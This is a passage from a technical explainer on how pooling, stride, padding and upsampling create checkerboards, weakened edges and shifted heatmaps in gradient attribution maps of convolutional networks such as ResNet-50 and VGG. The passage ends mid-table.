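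Most ties are between zeros, because a ReLU often precedes the pooling layer and sets whole regions of a feature map to zero. In these regions, the gradient goes to the top-left position of every pooling window, which forms a regular grid. The grid doesn't reach the image, because the ReLU passes no gradient where its output was zero, but it does appear in gradients recorded between the ReLU and the pooling layer.

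When tied values are positive, however, the ReLU lets the gradient through. Boustany points out that such ties occur where neighbouring pixels are identical, as in the plain backgrounds of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. There, the first position in each pooling window always receives the gradient, so the spikes form a regular grid.

Boustany also measured how much the choice matters in LeNet-5, a small network, using 1,000 random sets of weights. Dividing the gradient among tied positions instead of giving it to the first changed the result by no more than rounding error in 98.78% of cases, and by around 0.001 in the other 1.22%. These were gradients with respect to the weights, so the figures don't measure how much an attribution map would change.

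### How the pattern moves with the image

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting networks, finds that adding noise to the input of a convolutional network shifts the patterns in its attribution maps to other positions.

The pattern from max pooling with 2×2 windows depends on the input, so averaging gradients over images makes it fade. If each of the four positions is equally likely to hold the maximum, the average gradient approaches that of average pooling. The remaining unevenness, relative to the mean, is about √(3/N) for N images, or 1.73 for one image and 0.17 for a hundred. Averaging doesn't reduce the unevenness caused by overlapping windows in a strided convolution or a 3×3 max pool.

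In a single image, the spikes can still form a regular grid. Where a feature map rises steadily towards the bottom right, the maximum is in the bottom-right corner of every window, so the spikes are two positions apart. Where the map rises in another direction, the grid shifts by one position. A checkerboard in one gradient map therefore does not prove uneven overlap. The irregular noise that *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* attributes to max pooling is more likely in textured regions than in smooth ones.

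### Measuring the high frequencies

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of these effects in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024). They started from the observation that attribution methods that use the gradient at the pixels produced maps with more fine detail than methods, such as occlusion, that only alter the image and rerun the network. Grad-CAM fell in between.

To compare the maps, they took the Fourier transform of each one and averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images. They then averaged over all directions to get a curve with one amplitude per frequency, which they call the Fourier signature. They summarise this curve by the slope of its best-fit straight line. A steep negative slope means the map has little fine detail, and a slope near zero means it has a lot.

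The measure can't distinguish a regular grid from irregular noise with the same slope, because averaging over directions blurs the sharp peaks that a grid produces. It also doesn't show whether a pattern stays in place from image to image. Two identical grids one pixel apart have the same amplitudes, so averaging the amplitudes doesn't cancel the pattern, although averaging the gradients themselves would.

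Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the image, in three versions each of ResNet50V2 and VGG16. ResNet50V2 is a later design of ResNet-50 that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. The results appear as curves and pictures, without a table of slopes:

| Version | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with max pooling | Slope jumps at each downsampling step and stays stable between steps | Slope jumps at each pooling layer, and the layers in between smooth the gradient |
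| Untrained, with max pooling | Similar to the trained network | Slightly more high-frequency content than the trained network |
| With average pooling instead | Less high-frequency content, but some remains at the highest frequencies | Less high-frequency content after pooling than after the convolutions |

In ResNet50V2, the gradient had no strong pattern in the last stage, nearest the output. A checkerboard appeared after the gradient passed back through the first downsampling step, and it grew stronger towards the image. In their conference slides, Muzellec and colleagues describe the effect as cumulative over depth and "not alleviated by training". The untrained ResNet supports the second point, since its architecture alone produced the pattern. In VGG16, however, training seems to have reduced the effect a little.

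The evidence for accumulation is weaker because the feature maps double in height and width at each downsampling step, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from maps of different sizes are not comparable. The same problem affects the size of each jump. Comparing the max pooling and average pooling versions at the same layer avoids it.

They also varied the stride of the max pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1 reduced the high-frequency content that each layer added, while strides of 2 and 4 gave similar results. A pooling layer with stride 1 still selects maxima, so selection alone can't explain the whole effect. The small difference between strides 2 and 4 is also plausible, because deviations from the block's mean make up three quarters of the sum of squares with one spike in every 2×2 block, and fifteen sixteenths with one in every 4×4 block. But changing the stride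 changes the size of the feature maps, so the warning about slopes applies here too.

A further test examined whether the fine detail in the gradient is useful for predicting the network's output. For a small change ε to an image x, the output is approximately

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient ∇f(x) and measured how much the approximation error grew. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient even when only the lowest frequencies remained. It was larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and that removing them should improve attribution maps, which is the idea behind their filter, FORGrad.

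However, the result depends on the changes ε. In the product ε · ∇f(x), each frequency in the gradient is multiplied only by the same frequency in ε. If the changes to the image are smooth, the fine detail in the gradient has almost no effect on the prediction, even when the network is highly sensitive to single pixels. The test therefore supports ignoring the fine detail when the question is about objects or large patches.

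### Max pooling layers that only subsample

Muzellec and colleagues say max pooling is a primary source of the high frequencies, and their ResNet curves jump at "each max-pooling operation in between ResNet blocks". However, the original ResNet-50 has no max pooling between blocks, only a single max-pooling layer near the input.

The source code of Keras, a neural network library, shows where the others come from. In its ResNet50V2, the shortcut past a downsampling block is a max pooling layer with a 1×1 window and a stride of 2. Each window contains only one value, so taking the maximum changes nothing, and the layer only deletes every second row and column. TensorFlow-Slim's ResNet code, as displayed on Code Climate, uses the same established programming trick in a function called "subsample".

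In the backward pass, this layer therefore acts like the 1×1 convolution with stride 2 in the shortcuts of other ResNets. This layer and the 3×3 strided convolution beside it both have fixed gradient patterns, and neither selects among competing values.

Muzellec and colleagues very probably used this version of the network, since Keras also uses the name "ResNet50V2" and the stage name "conv5". The Keras code fits their observations well. In an older version, the last blocks of conv2, conv3 and conv4 have a stride of 2 and conv5 has no such stride, which would explain why the gradient in conv5 had no strong pattern. The shortcut also has no weights, so an untrained network should show the same grid as a trained one.

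The only real max pooling layer in ResNet50V2 comes right after the first convolution, with no ReLU in between. Keras pads this layer's input with zeros instead of negative infinity. If all the input values in a window at the top or left edge are negative, a padding zero becomes the maximum and that window's gradient is lost.

Replacing max pooling with average pooling also doesn't isolate the effect of max pooling in ResNet50V2, because the modified network had average pooling in place of its strided convolutions as well, according to the paper's appendix. The drop in high frequencies could come from either change. If the new pooling layers in the shortcuts kept the 1×1 window, this replacement had no effect there, because the maximum and the average of a single number are the same. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the remaining high frequencies may come from striding, which would be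 possible only if the modified network still had some strided layers.

### What the VGG16 results add

VGG16 is a much cleaner test. All its convolutions have stride 1, and it has no shortcuts. Its five max pooling layers have 2×2 windows with stride 2, which don't overlap, so uneven overlap can't explain a jump in high frequencies at these layers. The comparison with average pooling changes only how each window divides its gradient. The jump therefore shows that max pooling adds high frequencies to gradients.

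The difference between the max-pooling and average-pooling versions is larger than the amount of high-frequency content max pooling adds, because average pooling removes high frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues found less fine detail in the gradients after average pooling than in those after a convolution. Some of the pattern after max pooling may also come from ties between zeros, if they recorded the gradient before it passed back through the ReLU. That part would not reach an attribution map of the image.

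The effect also occurs in networks without max pooling. Muzellec and colleagues report that their results for ResNet50V2 agree with those for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, which both lack max pooling layers. They attribute the transformer's smoother gradients to its lack of max pooling and striding, although its initial patch step is equivalent to a convolution with a large stride.

Later papers repeat the diagnosis, relying on Muzellec and colleagues for the claim. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) attributes the high frequencies mainly to max pooling and striding, which matches the evidence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) mentions only pooling as the likely reason gradient methods perform poorly on convolutional networks. For ResNets, it remains unknown how much of the high-frequency content comes from max pooling itself rather than striding. An experiment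 could measure this by replacing only the 3×3 max pool near the image and leaving every strided convolution and shortcut unchanged.

### Noise from other sources

Some of the noise in a gradient map has causes other than downsampling. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists three older explanations: the scattered pixels may really matter to the network, the gradient may jump from place to place because of ReLU and max pooling, or important features may have small gradients because the score has levelled off.

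Their own explanation is that networks don't filter out irrelevant features. They trained a network on small photographs with a 10×10 patch of random noise over the top-left corner. The patch contained no information about the category, and test accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient maps were nonzero there. Gradient maps can therefore highlight irrelevant pixels, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of ReLU from that of pooling.

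*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies in any network. These frequencies describe how rapidly the output changes as one pixel's value changes, whereas those Muzellec and colleagues study describe how rapidly an attribution map changes from one pixel to the next. The proof may help explain why gradients are unstable under small changes to an image, but it doesn't predict a checkerboard pattern.

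### Other backward rules for pooling

An attribution method doesn't have to use the exact derivative of max pooling. The derivative follows a winner-takes-all rule, as the largest value receives everything. Under proportional redistribution, each position instead receives a share that matches its share of the window's total. If R is the amount that arrives at a window with values a₁ to a₄, then position i receives

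Rᵢ = R · aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

In the top-left window of the 4×4 example, the values 1, 3, 2 and 0 would receive 0.67, 2, 1.33 and 0 instead of 0, 4, 0 and 0. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs one layer at a time, can use either rule.

Kim, Seo and colleagues offer proportional redistribution as an option in their method, RectGrad, to improve the visual quality of the maps, and they show results with and without it. By default, RectGrad treats pooling as ordinary backpropagation does and changes only the backward pass through ReLU, where it blocks units whose activation times gradient falls below a threshold.

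The proportional rule has the clearest advantage when two values are almost equal. If a window contains 5.0 and 4.9, winner-takes-all gives the 4.9 nothing, although removing the 5.0 would lower the output by only 0.1. Proportional redistribution gives them nearly equal shares. The resulting map is smoother and less likely to change completely when a little noise reverses their order.

But the shares no longer describe how the network responds to a tiny change, since slightly increasing the 4.9 would leave the output at 5.0. A smoother map is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The rule also needs non-negative values, such as those after a ReLU, and a separate convention for windows that contain only zeros. If the values have mixed signs, their total can be close to zero, which can make the shares arbitrarily large. In the Keras version of ResNet50V2, no ReLU precedes the 3×3 max pool,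 so proportional redistribution could make the map noisier than the exact gradient.

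## Zeroed and weakened rows and columns from sizes that do not fit the stride

When the size of a feature map doesn't fit the stride of a downsampling layer, the kernel stops short of the bottom and right edges. Attribution maps can then have blank or faint strips along those two edges, whatever the image shows there.

### The leftover rule

Let o be the output size along one axis. The last placement of the kernel ends at position s(o − 1) + k of the padded input, which has n + 2p positions. The number of positions beyond it is the remainder that the rounding in the output-size formula discards:

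r = (n + 2p) − [s(o − 1) + k] = (n + 2p − k) mod s

The same remainder r appears in the backward pass. Dumoulin and Visin show that a transposed convolution needs r extra rows and columns of zeros at the bottom and right to restore the input's size.

The outermost p positions on each side are padding, so the kernel misses only padding if r is at most p. If r is greater than p, it also misses r − p real rows and r − p real columns. This assumes the kernel is at least as large as the stride, because a smaller kernel also leaves gaps between its placements.

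The remainder is at most s − 1, so a layer with stride 2 and one ring of padding always covers every real row. The layers that can miss real rows are mostly those without padding, such as 2×2 pools and the patch layers of vision transformers.

For a 2×2 pool with stride 2 on a 7×7 feature map, r = (7 − 2) mod 2 = 1, and there is no padding to absorb it:

```
position     1  2  3  4  5  6  7

window 1     x  x
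window 2           x  x
window 3                 x  x
```

The seventh row and column contain 13 of the 49 cells, more than a quarter of the map. The pooled output does not depend on these cells, so their gradient through the pool is exactly zero, and covering them in an occlusion test changes nothing. Unlike the scattered zeros from max pooling, these zeros are in the same place for every image, and switching to average pooling does not remove them.

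### Blank pixels and weakened pixels

If the first layer of the network misses rows, the blank strip is in the image itself. ConvNeXt begins with a 4×4 convolution with stride 4 and no padding. On a 226×226 image, r = (226 − 4) mod 4 = 2, so the last two rows and columns, 900 pixels in all, never enter the network. Cropping them to leave a 224×224 image would give exactly the same scores. A 16×16 patch layer with stride 16 could miss up to 15 rows, though vision transformers usually take images of a fixed size that fits.

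Deeper in a network, the convolutions before the layer usually prevent exact zeros at the pixels. Suppose a pool misses the last d positions of its input, and the stride-1 convolutions just before it spread each value over h positions to either side. The last position in the input to those convolutions can still affect the output if h is at least d. A 2×2 pool with stride 2 misses at most one position, and a padded 3-wide convolution spreads each value by one position to either side, so one such convolution is enough to make the edge weak rather than blank.

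Take a row of 28 pixels that passes through three rounds of a padded 3-wide convolution and a 2-wide pool with stride 2. The pools reduce it to 14, 7 and 3 positions. The first two pools fit, and the third misses the seventh position. Counting paths backward from the three outputs gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 at the input of the third pool. Each convolution then replaces a count with the sum of itself and its neighbours, and each earlier pool copies every count to two positions. The counts at the inputs of the three convolutions are:

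```
 7 positions    2 3 3 3 3 2 1

14 positions    4 7 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 8 7 5 4 2

28 pixels       8 15 18 22 23 25 26 27 ... 27
                26 25 23 22 19 17 14 13 10 8 4
```

The first pixel has 8 paths, pixels well inside the row have 27, and the last pixel has 4. A 32-pixel row, which fits all three pools, would have 8 at both ends. The drop from 27 to 8 is therefore ordinary border fading, which happens at any size, and the missed position causes the further drop from 8 to 4. The weak strip is 11 pixels wide on the right and 7 on the left. The extra four pixels are the distance between neighbouring positions in the map that lost a position.

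On an image, this gives 64 paths at the top-left corner, 729 in the middle and 16 at the bottom-right corner. As with checkerboards, the gradient would vary less than the path count. The bottom-right corner has less than one forty-fifth as many paths as the middle, but with independent random weights that average zero, its gradient would typically be about one seventh as large.

### VGG-19 at 127 pixels

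VGG-19 has five pools of this kind. A size fits all of them if it is a multiple of 32, as 224 is. At 127 pixels, every pool misses a row and a column:

| Pool | Input size | Output size | Height of the missed row in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 63 | 1 |
| 2 | 63 | 31 | 2 |
| 3 | 31 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The last column gives the height of each missed row in image pixels, using the total stride at that point. The heights add up to 31. The three remaining rows of cells correspond to three 32-pixel blocks, or 96 pixels, and the other 31 pixels lie below them. With the missed columns included, 43% of the image's area lies outside the blocks. One more pixel per side would avoid the loss, since 128 halves evenly to 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4.

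This 43% is not blank in an attribution map. VGG-19 has at least two 3×3 convolutions before every pool, so even the last pixel has routes to the output, though fewer. The path-count map that Alsallakh and colleagues computed for this case in *Mind the Pad* is visibly weaker towards the bottom right. Since the count ends at the last convolution, before the fifth pool, the map should reflect only four of the five losses.

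A faint bottom-right region in such a network's gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the object there is irrelevant. The same object might have a stronger gradient in the upper left, where more paths lead to the output.

### Missed padding in ResNets

Apart from the 1×1 strided convolutions, which skip positions anyway, the downsampling layers of a ResNet have padding, so they don't miss any real rows at the bottom or columns at the right. In both the first convolution, with a 7×7 kernel and padding 3, and the layers with a 3×3 kernel and padding 1, n + 2p − k equals n − 1. Dividing this by the stride of 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd.

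For a 224-pixel image, the inputs to all five downsampling layers have even sizes, so each layer misses one row of padding at the bottom and one column at the right. The 3×3 layers have only one row or column of padding on each side, so their padding has an effect only at the top and left. The first convolution still covers two of its three padding rows at the bottom.

Missing only padding still weakens the last real row. With a 3-wide kernel, stride 2 and padding 1, the kernel covers the positions of a 5-position and a 6-position input this many times:

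```
5 positions     1  2  1  2  1
6 positions     1  2  1  2  1  1
```

In a longer input, the next kernel placement would cover the sixth position again. Here that placement doesn't fit, so the position is covered once instead of twice.

The effect builds up over the five downsampling layers. In *Mind the Pad*, the path-count map of ResNet-50 is symmetric for a 257-pixel image, which fits the stride at all five layers. For a 256-pixel image, the map is weaker at the bottom and right, and its centre shifts up and to the left. Alternating the padded side from one downsampling layer to the next could correct this.

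It would not correct the second effect, which is on the learned weights. The strided 3×3 convolution in ResNet-50's last stage turns a 14×14 map into a 7×7 map. The kernel's top row lies on padding zeros in 7 of the 49 placements, and its bottom row never does. The kernel can adapt to this difference during training.

To test this, Alsallakh and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 models for *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, one on 224-pixel images and one on 225-pixel images. For every 3×3 convolution, they separately averaged the kernels and the 3×3 input patches that the kernels multiply. Almost all the average patches were symmetric. The clear exceptions were all in the 224-pixel model, nearly always at the three strided layers or the layers just before them. The average kernels of the strided layers were lopsided in a similar way. These asymmetries disappeared at 225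 pixels.

Since the photographs were the same, the skew must come largely from the layer arithmetic. But the strength of the skew doesn't simply follow the number of zeros. One of the most lopsided kernels was in the strided layer of stage 2, where the kernel's top row lies on padding in fewer than 4% of placements. Another kernel was lopsided although its average input patch was not, and it too became symmetric at 225 pixels.

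VGG-16, by contrast, has no padding in its pools, so its first pool misses a real row at 225 pixels. *Mind the Pad* still found that most of the network's average kernels remained highly symmetric after training at that size. Missing real rows weakens the edge of an attribution map without noticeably skewing the weights.

In the backward pass, a skewed kernel sends more of the gradient to one side of each window, which shifts the gradient sideways by a fraction of a position. Positions at the input of the last stage are 16 pixels apart, so even a small fraction could amount to a few pixels in the image. The skew alone does not strengthen the checkerboard, because with stride 2, moving weight between the two ends of a 3-wide kernel leaves the phase sums unchanged.

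### Accuracy at 224 and 225 pixels

*Mind the Pad* also reports whether the uneven padding affects accuracy. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers on 225-pixel images, made by adding a row and a column of constant values to 224-pixel images on randomly chosen sides. The larger images therefore contained no extra information. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, has the same five-step downsampling as the ResNets.

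| Network | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 225 pixels | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

The gains are small, and the table does not show how much results vary across training runs. The same paper's appendix lists 76.15% for a ResNet-50 with zero padding at 224 pixels, half a point above the figure in the table, so differences between training runs or set-ups can be as large as the gains. Still, all five networks improved. If the size made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 32 times.

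As a control, the researchers trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226-pixel images and found no further improvement. They take this as evidence that even padding, not the larger image, explains the gain. But a 226-pixel image has uneven padding only at the first layer. After that, its feature maps are the same sizes as those of a 225-pixel image (113, 57, 29, 15 and 8). The control therefore can't rule out that the gain comes from larger feature maps, since the last map of a ResNet has 64 cells at 225 pixels and 49 at 224.

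Two other comparisons avoid this problem by keeping the image at 224 pixels and changing the padding. Circular padding, which fills each border with values from the opposite side of the map, raised ResNet-18 from 69.93% to 70.28%, nearly the same gain as with the 225-pixel images. Partial convolution, which treats the padding as missing data and rescales the sum to compensate, raised ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.61%. Both made the average kernels highly symmetric. Because both also change how the network handles all four borders, they don't isolate the effect of the unevenness either. Together with the 225-pixel results, though, they suggest that the unevenness probably causes at least part of the loss in accuracy.

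### Image sizes that suit a network

For a ResNet, the remainders in the five downsampling layers can be read from the image size. Each layer turns n − 1 into ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ and leaves the remainder of that division. The five remainders are therefore the last five binary digits of n − 1, with the final digit belonging to the first layer:

```
size    size − 1 in binary    layers that miss padding

224     110 11111             all five
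225     111 00000             none
226     111 00001             the first
```

The pattern repeats every 32 pixels, and the sizes without loss are 193, 225, 257 and so on. For VGG networks, the digits are those of n itself, so the sizes without loss are 192, 224 and 256. No size suits both families. The usual 224 pixels, a convention from the early classifier AlexNet, causes no loss in VGG networks but is the worst case for a ResNet.

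Accuracy also varies periodically with image size. *Mind the Pool* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reported that convolutional networks can "overfit the input size", meaning that their accuracy is significantly lower at some sizes than at others. The paper's conference slides show the periodic pattern for a ResNet-18 and attribute it to downsampling layers that leave part of their input unused. Training at one size skews the weights to suit the remainders at that size, which can differ at other sizes.

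The proposed remedy, spatially balanced pooling, switches randomly between variants of the downsampling layer during training so that the weights don't adapt to a consistent pattern. The paper reports better accuracy at arbitrary sizes and more stable results when the image shifts. The aim was accuracy, but a network without skewed weights should also have less lopsided attribution maps.

Accuracy can also change with image size for reasons other than remainders. Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, found that each network they studied performed best at a particular input size, and that larger images were not always better. Rescaling a photograph changes the size of its objects relative to the kernels, regardless of the remainders. A periodic rise and fall in accuracy over neighbouring sizes is therefore better evidence of a stride problem than a difference between two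 sizes far apart.

### Rounding up and SAME padding

Pooling layers in common libraries can also round the output size up instead of down. A 2×2 pool then turns the 7×7 map into a 4×4 map, and the last window in every row and column extends past the edge.

This avoids the blank strip but can make the edge too bright. Suppose all the pooled outputs have the same derivative. In an average pool, an interior cell shares its window with three others and receives a quarter of that derivative. A cell in the last row shares its window with one other real cell and receives half, and the corner cell receives all of it. The edge is therefore twice as bright as the interior, and the corner four times as bright. Max pooling gives the same shares on average if every real cell in a window is equally likely to hold the maximum. An average pool that always divides by four, including in incomplete windows,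 would keep the gradient uniform.

TensorFlow, another widely used neural network library, offers a padding mode called SAME that chooses the amount of padding to fit the size. According to the source text on Code Climate, the output size is n/s rounded up, and the layer adds the smallest total padding P that produces it:

P = max(k − s, 0) if s divides n, and otherwise P = max(k − (n mod s), 0)

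If the kernel is at least as large as the stride, replacing 2p with P in the leftover rule gives r = 0 in both cases, so the kernel covers every real row and all the padding.

The padding can still be uneven. When P is odd, the extra row goes at the bottom and the extra column at the right, as TensorFlow's documentation explains, whereas PyTorch pads both sides equally. In an example from *The Tensorflow Padding Algorithm* (2019), a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 on a 256-pixel image needs only one row of padding in total, which goes at the bottom. PyTorch with padding 1 adds a row at each end and leaves the bottom one unused. The kernel placements therefore differ by one pixel:

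| Padding | Rows under the first placement | Rows under the last placement |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, padding 1 | padding, 1, 2 | 254, 255, 256 |
| TensorFlow, SAME | 1, 2, 3 | 255, 256, padding |

The weakened edge is at the bottom and right in PyTorch and at the top and left in TensorFlow. The checkerboard also moves, because the kernel covers the even-numbered rows twice in PyTorch, apart from the last, and the odd-numbered rows twice in TensorFlow, apart from the first. Copying a network's weights from one library to the other without adjusting the padding can therefore move both the weakened edge and the checkerboard in its attribution maps. The one-position offsets also add up over the layers and can displace a Grad-CAM heatmap. At odd sizes such as 225, the two libraries place this kernel identically.

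### Ordinary fading at the borders

Path counts fall towards all four borders even when every size fits the stride. A 3×3 kernel with stride 1 and one ring of zero padding covers an interior position nine times, an edge position six times and a corner four times. The missing placements would be centred outside the map. Without padding, the kernel covers the corner only once, so zero padding reduces this drop but does not remove it.

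In *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, Alsallakh and colleagues give a formula for how far the fading reaches into the image. For ordinary kernels without gaps between their weights, it is:

E = Σᵢ (kᵢ − pᵢ − sᵢ) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

In the 28-pixel example, each convolution adds 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 multiplied by the product of the earlier strides, and the pools add nothing. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels, which matches the left end of the row. The formula gives 118 pixels for VGG-19, and the paper gives 180 for ResNet-50. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from a border, so in both networks the fading covers the whole image, and even the central pixels have fewer paths than they would in a larger image.

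Border fading is gradual, is about equally strong on opposite sides, and remains if the image grows by a pixel. Weakening from a size that does not fit the stride appears on only two sides, and one extra pixel can remove it or bring it back. The content of the photograph can hide either pattern in a single gradient map.

Circular padding and mirror padding that includes the border pixels both remove the fading from the path counts. With mirror padding, however, a 3×3 kernel reaches the corner pixel through only four of its nine weights, some of them several times, so the gradient of a trained network can still differ there. Switching to either kind of padding also doesn't fix a size that doesn't fit the stride. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues switched a traffic-light detector to mirror padding. It then detected lights near the borders better, but the right and bottom borders remained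 difficult because the image size still caused uneven padding.

Some of the pattern near a border may also reflect information that the network uses. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that convolutional layers can use border effects to learn filters that respond only at particular places in the image, even far from the border. Border effects can reach that far because stacked layers make each output depend on a region that is often several times the size of the image. *Mind the Pad* points out that several studies linking zero padding to this sensitivity to position used image sizes that cause uneven padding, so the unevenness may be part of the mechanism.

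## Loss of resolution and misplaced heatmaps

Each downsampling layer reduces the number of locations that can be distinguished in an attribution map. This matters most for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the last feature maps, where each cell corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. Enlarging such a map to the size of the image hides how coarse it is, and in ResNets it usually also places the map too far down and to the right.

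### From 49 values to 50,176 pixels

Bilinear upsampling usually turns the 49 values of a ResNet-50 Grad-CAM map into the 50,176 pixels of the overlay by giving each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values. This step does not use the photograph, so two photographs that produce the same 49 values get identical heatmaps, even if one shows a thin branch and the other a round fruit.

Bilinear upsampling can also add shapes that are absent from the low-resolution map. Around a single bright cell, it produces diamond-shaped contours near the peak and creases along the row and column through the cell's centre. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, noticed cross and diamond patterns in Grad-CAM maps and attributed them to this upsampling.

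For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's 49 values, before it removes the negative ones, correctly show how much each cell contributed to the category's score, but not which pixels the cell's value came from. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) considers networks that, like ResNet-50, end with an average over all cells and one linear layer. Applying that linear layer to each cell separately gives every cell its own category scores, and their average is exactly the score for the whole image. Grad-CAM's values before the removal are these cell scores divided by 49, apart from a constant.

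### How much of the image a cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a chain of layers:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

In ResNet-50, the first convolution adds 6·1 and the max pooling layer adds 2·2, which makes 11 pixels. Continuing through PyTorch's version of the network gives:

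| Last layer of | Grid | Distance between cells in pixels | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 4 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 8 | 91 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 16 | 267 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 32 | 427 |

Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels instead of 427 for the ResNet-50 in TensorFlow-Slim, where each stride after the first two comes one block earlier. Both receptive fields are wider than the image. In PyTorch's version, 36 of the 49 final cells can depend on every pixel. The other 13, in the first row and column, can depend on all but a strip at most 10 pixels wide at the far edge.

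This theoretical receptive field exaggerates a cell's practical reach, because pixels near the middle have far more paths to the cell than pixels near the rim. With three stride-1 convolutions of width 3, the path counts across the seven pixels of the field are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. As layers accumulate, the counts approach a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that for n such layers with equal weights and kernel size k, the standard deviation of this curve is

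σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

Going from 12 layers to 48 widens the theoretical receptive field almost fourfold, from 25 to 97 pixels, but only doubles σ. The effective receptive field is the region with a noticeable influence. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels to about 150.

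Kim and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the central cell in ResNet-50's final feature map, averaging over bird photographs as in their dead pixel test, and fitted a Gaussian to the result. Its standard deviation was 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. The effective field is much narrower than 427 pixels but much wider than the 32 pixels between cells. According to the fitted Gaussian, less than 5% of the cell's sensitivity lies within the 32×32 pixels around its centre.

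### What a bright cell locates

A bright cell therefore means that something in a wide region raised the score, most probably near the middle of that region, though pixels beyond those beneath the cell may have mattered. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that in the worst case an upsampled map gives no credit to the pixel responsible for a prediction. Ordinary classifiers are trained without the per-pixel labels that, according to the book, teach each cell of a segmentation network to describe the area around it.

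Karjauv's experiments suggest how often evidence appears away from the object. Karjauv took ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects and counted those in which at least one cell entirely outside the boxes scored the correct category highest. Karjauv then covered the objects and counted again.

| Network | Original images | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
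| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |

In ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, many background cells evidently relied on the object next to them, since they stopped indicating its category when the object was covered. In ResNet-50 the drop is small, so most of its background cells seem to have responded to the surroundings, such as a web around a spider. Covering an object also makes the picture unnatural, which can change the scores for other reasons. Still, a heatmap can spill over the edge of an object because of either the object or its surroundings, and the two cases can't be told apart from the heatmap alone.

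The shape of the receptive field can also appear in the map. DeepLab, a segmentation network, uses kernels with gaps between their weights, which gives its cells checkerboard-like receptive fields. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that class activation maps of DeepLab show a checkerboard pattern even when the image contains a single object.

Some researchers have replaced bilinear upsampling with upsampling based on the receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) does so for classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples, after finding that in most earlier networks of this kind every cell depended on the whole image. Kim, Koo and colleagues spread each cell's value over the image using a Gaussian as wide as the measured effective receptive field. For VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has cells 16 pixels apart, they found a standard deviation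 of about 32 pixels.

The new method's maps are smoother and wider than Grad-CAM's. When VGG-16 received only the parts of the image that the heatmap kept visible, its confidence fell by 21.9% on average, compared with 46.6% for Grad-CAM. Much of this advantage came from the larger visible area. When both methods kept half of the pixels, the drops were 39.9% and 47.9%. The new method also weights the feature maps differently, so the remaining gain isn't due to the upsampling alone. Still, the wider regions arguably show more accurately what a feature-map cell depends on.

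### The 15.5-pixel shift

Even the centre of a blob can be in the wrong place. Araujo and colleagues also derive the centre of each cell's receptive field. Counting cells and pixels from 0, the centre for cell j is

cⱼ = S·j − Σₗ (pₗ − (kₗ − 1)/2) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

where S is the total stride and pₗ the padding at the top or left. If every layer has a padding of (k − 1)/2, the sum is zero and the centres lie at 0, S, 2S and so on. All the layers of PyTorch's ResNet-50 meet this condition, so for a 224-pixel image the seven centres along each axis are 0, 32, 64, 96, 128, 160 and 192.

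Ordinary bilinear upsampling divides each side of the image into seven equal blocks and places each value at the middle of its block. The first block covers pixels 0 to 31, so the first value falls at 15.5. Some software instead aligns the corners, so that the first value falls on the first pixel and the last value on the last pixel.

```
cell                          0     1     2      3      4      5      6

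receptive-field centre        0    32    64     96    128    160    192
ordinary upsampling        15.5  47.5  79.5  111.5  143.5  175.5  207.5
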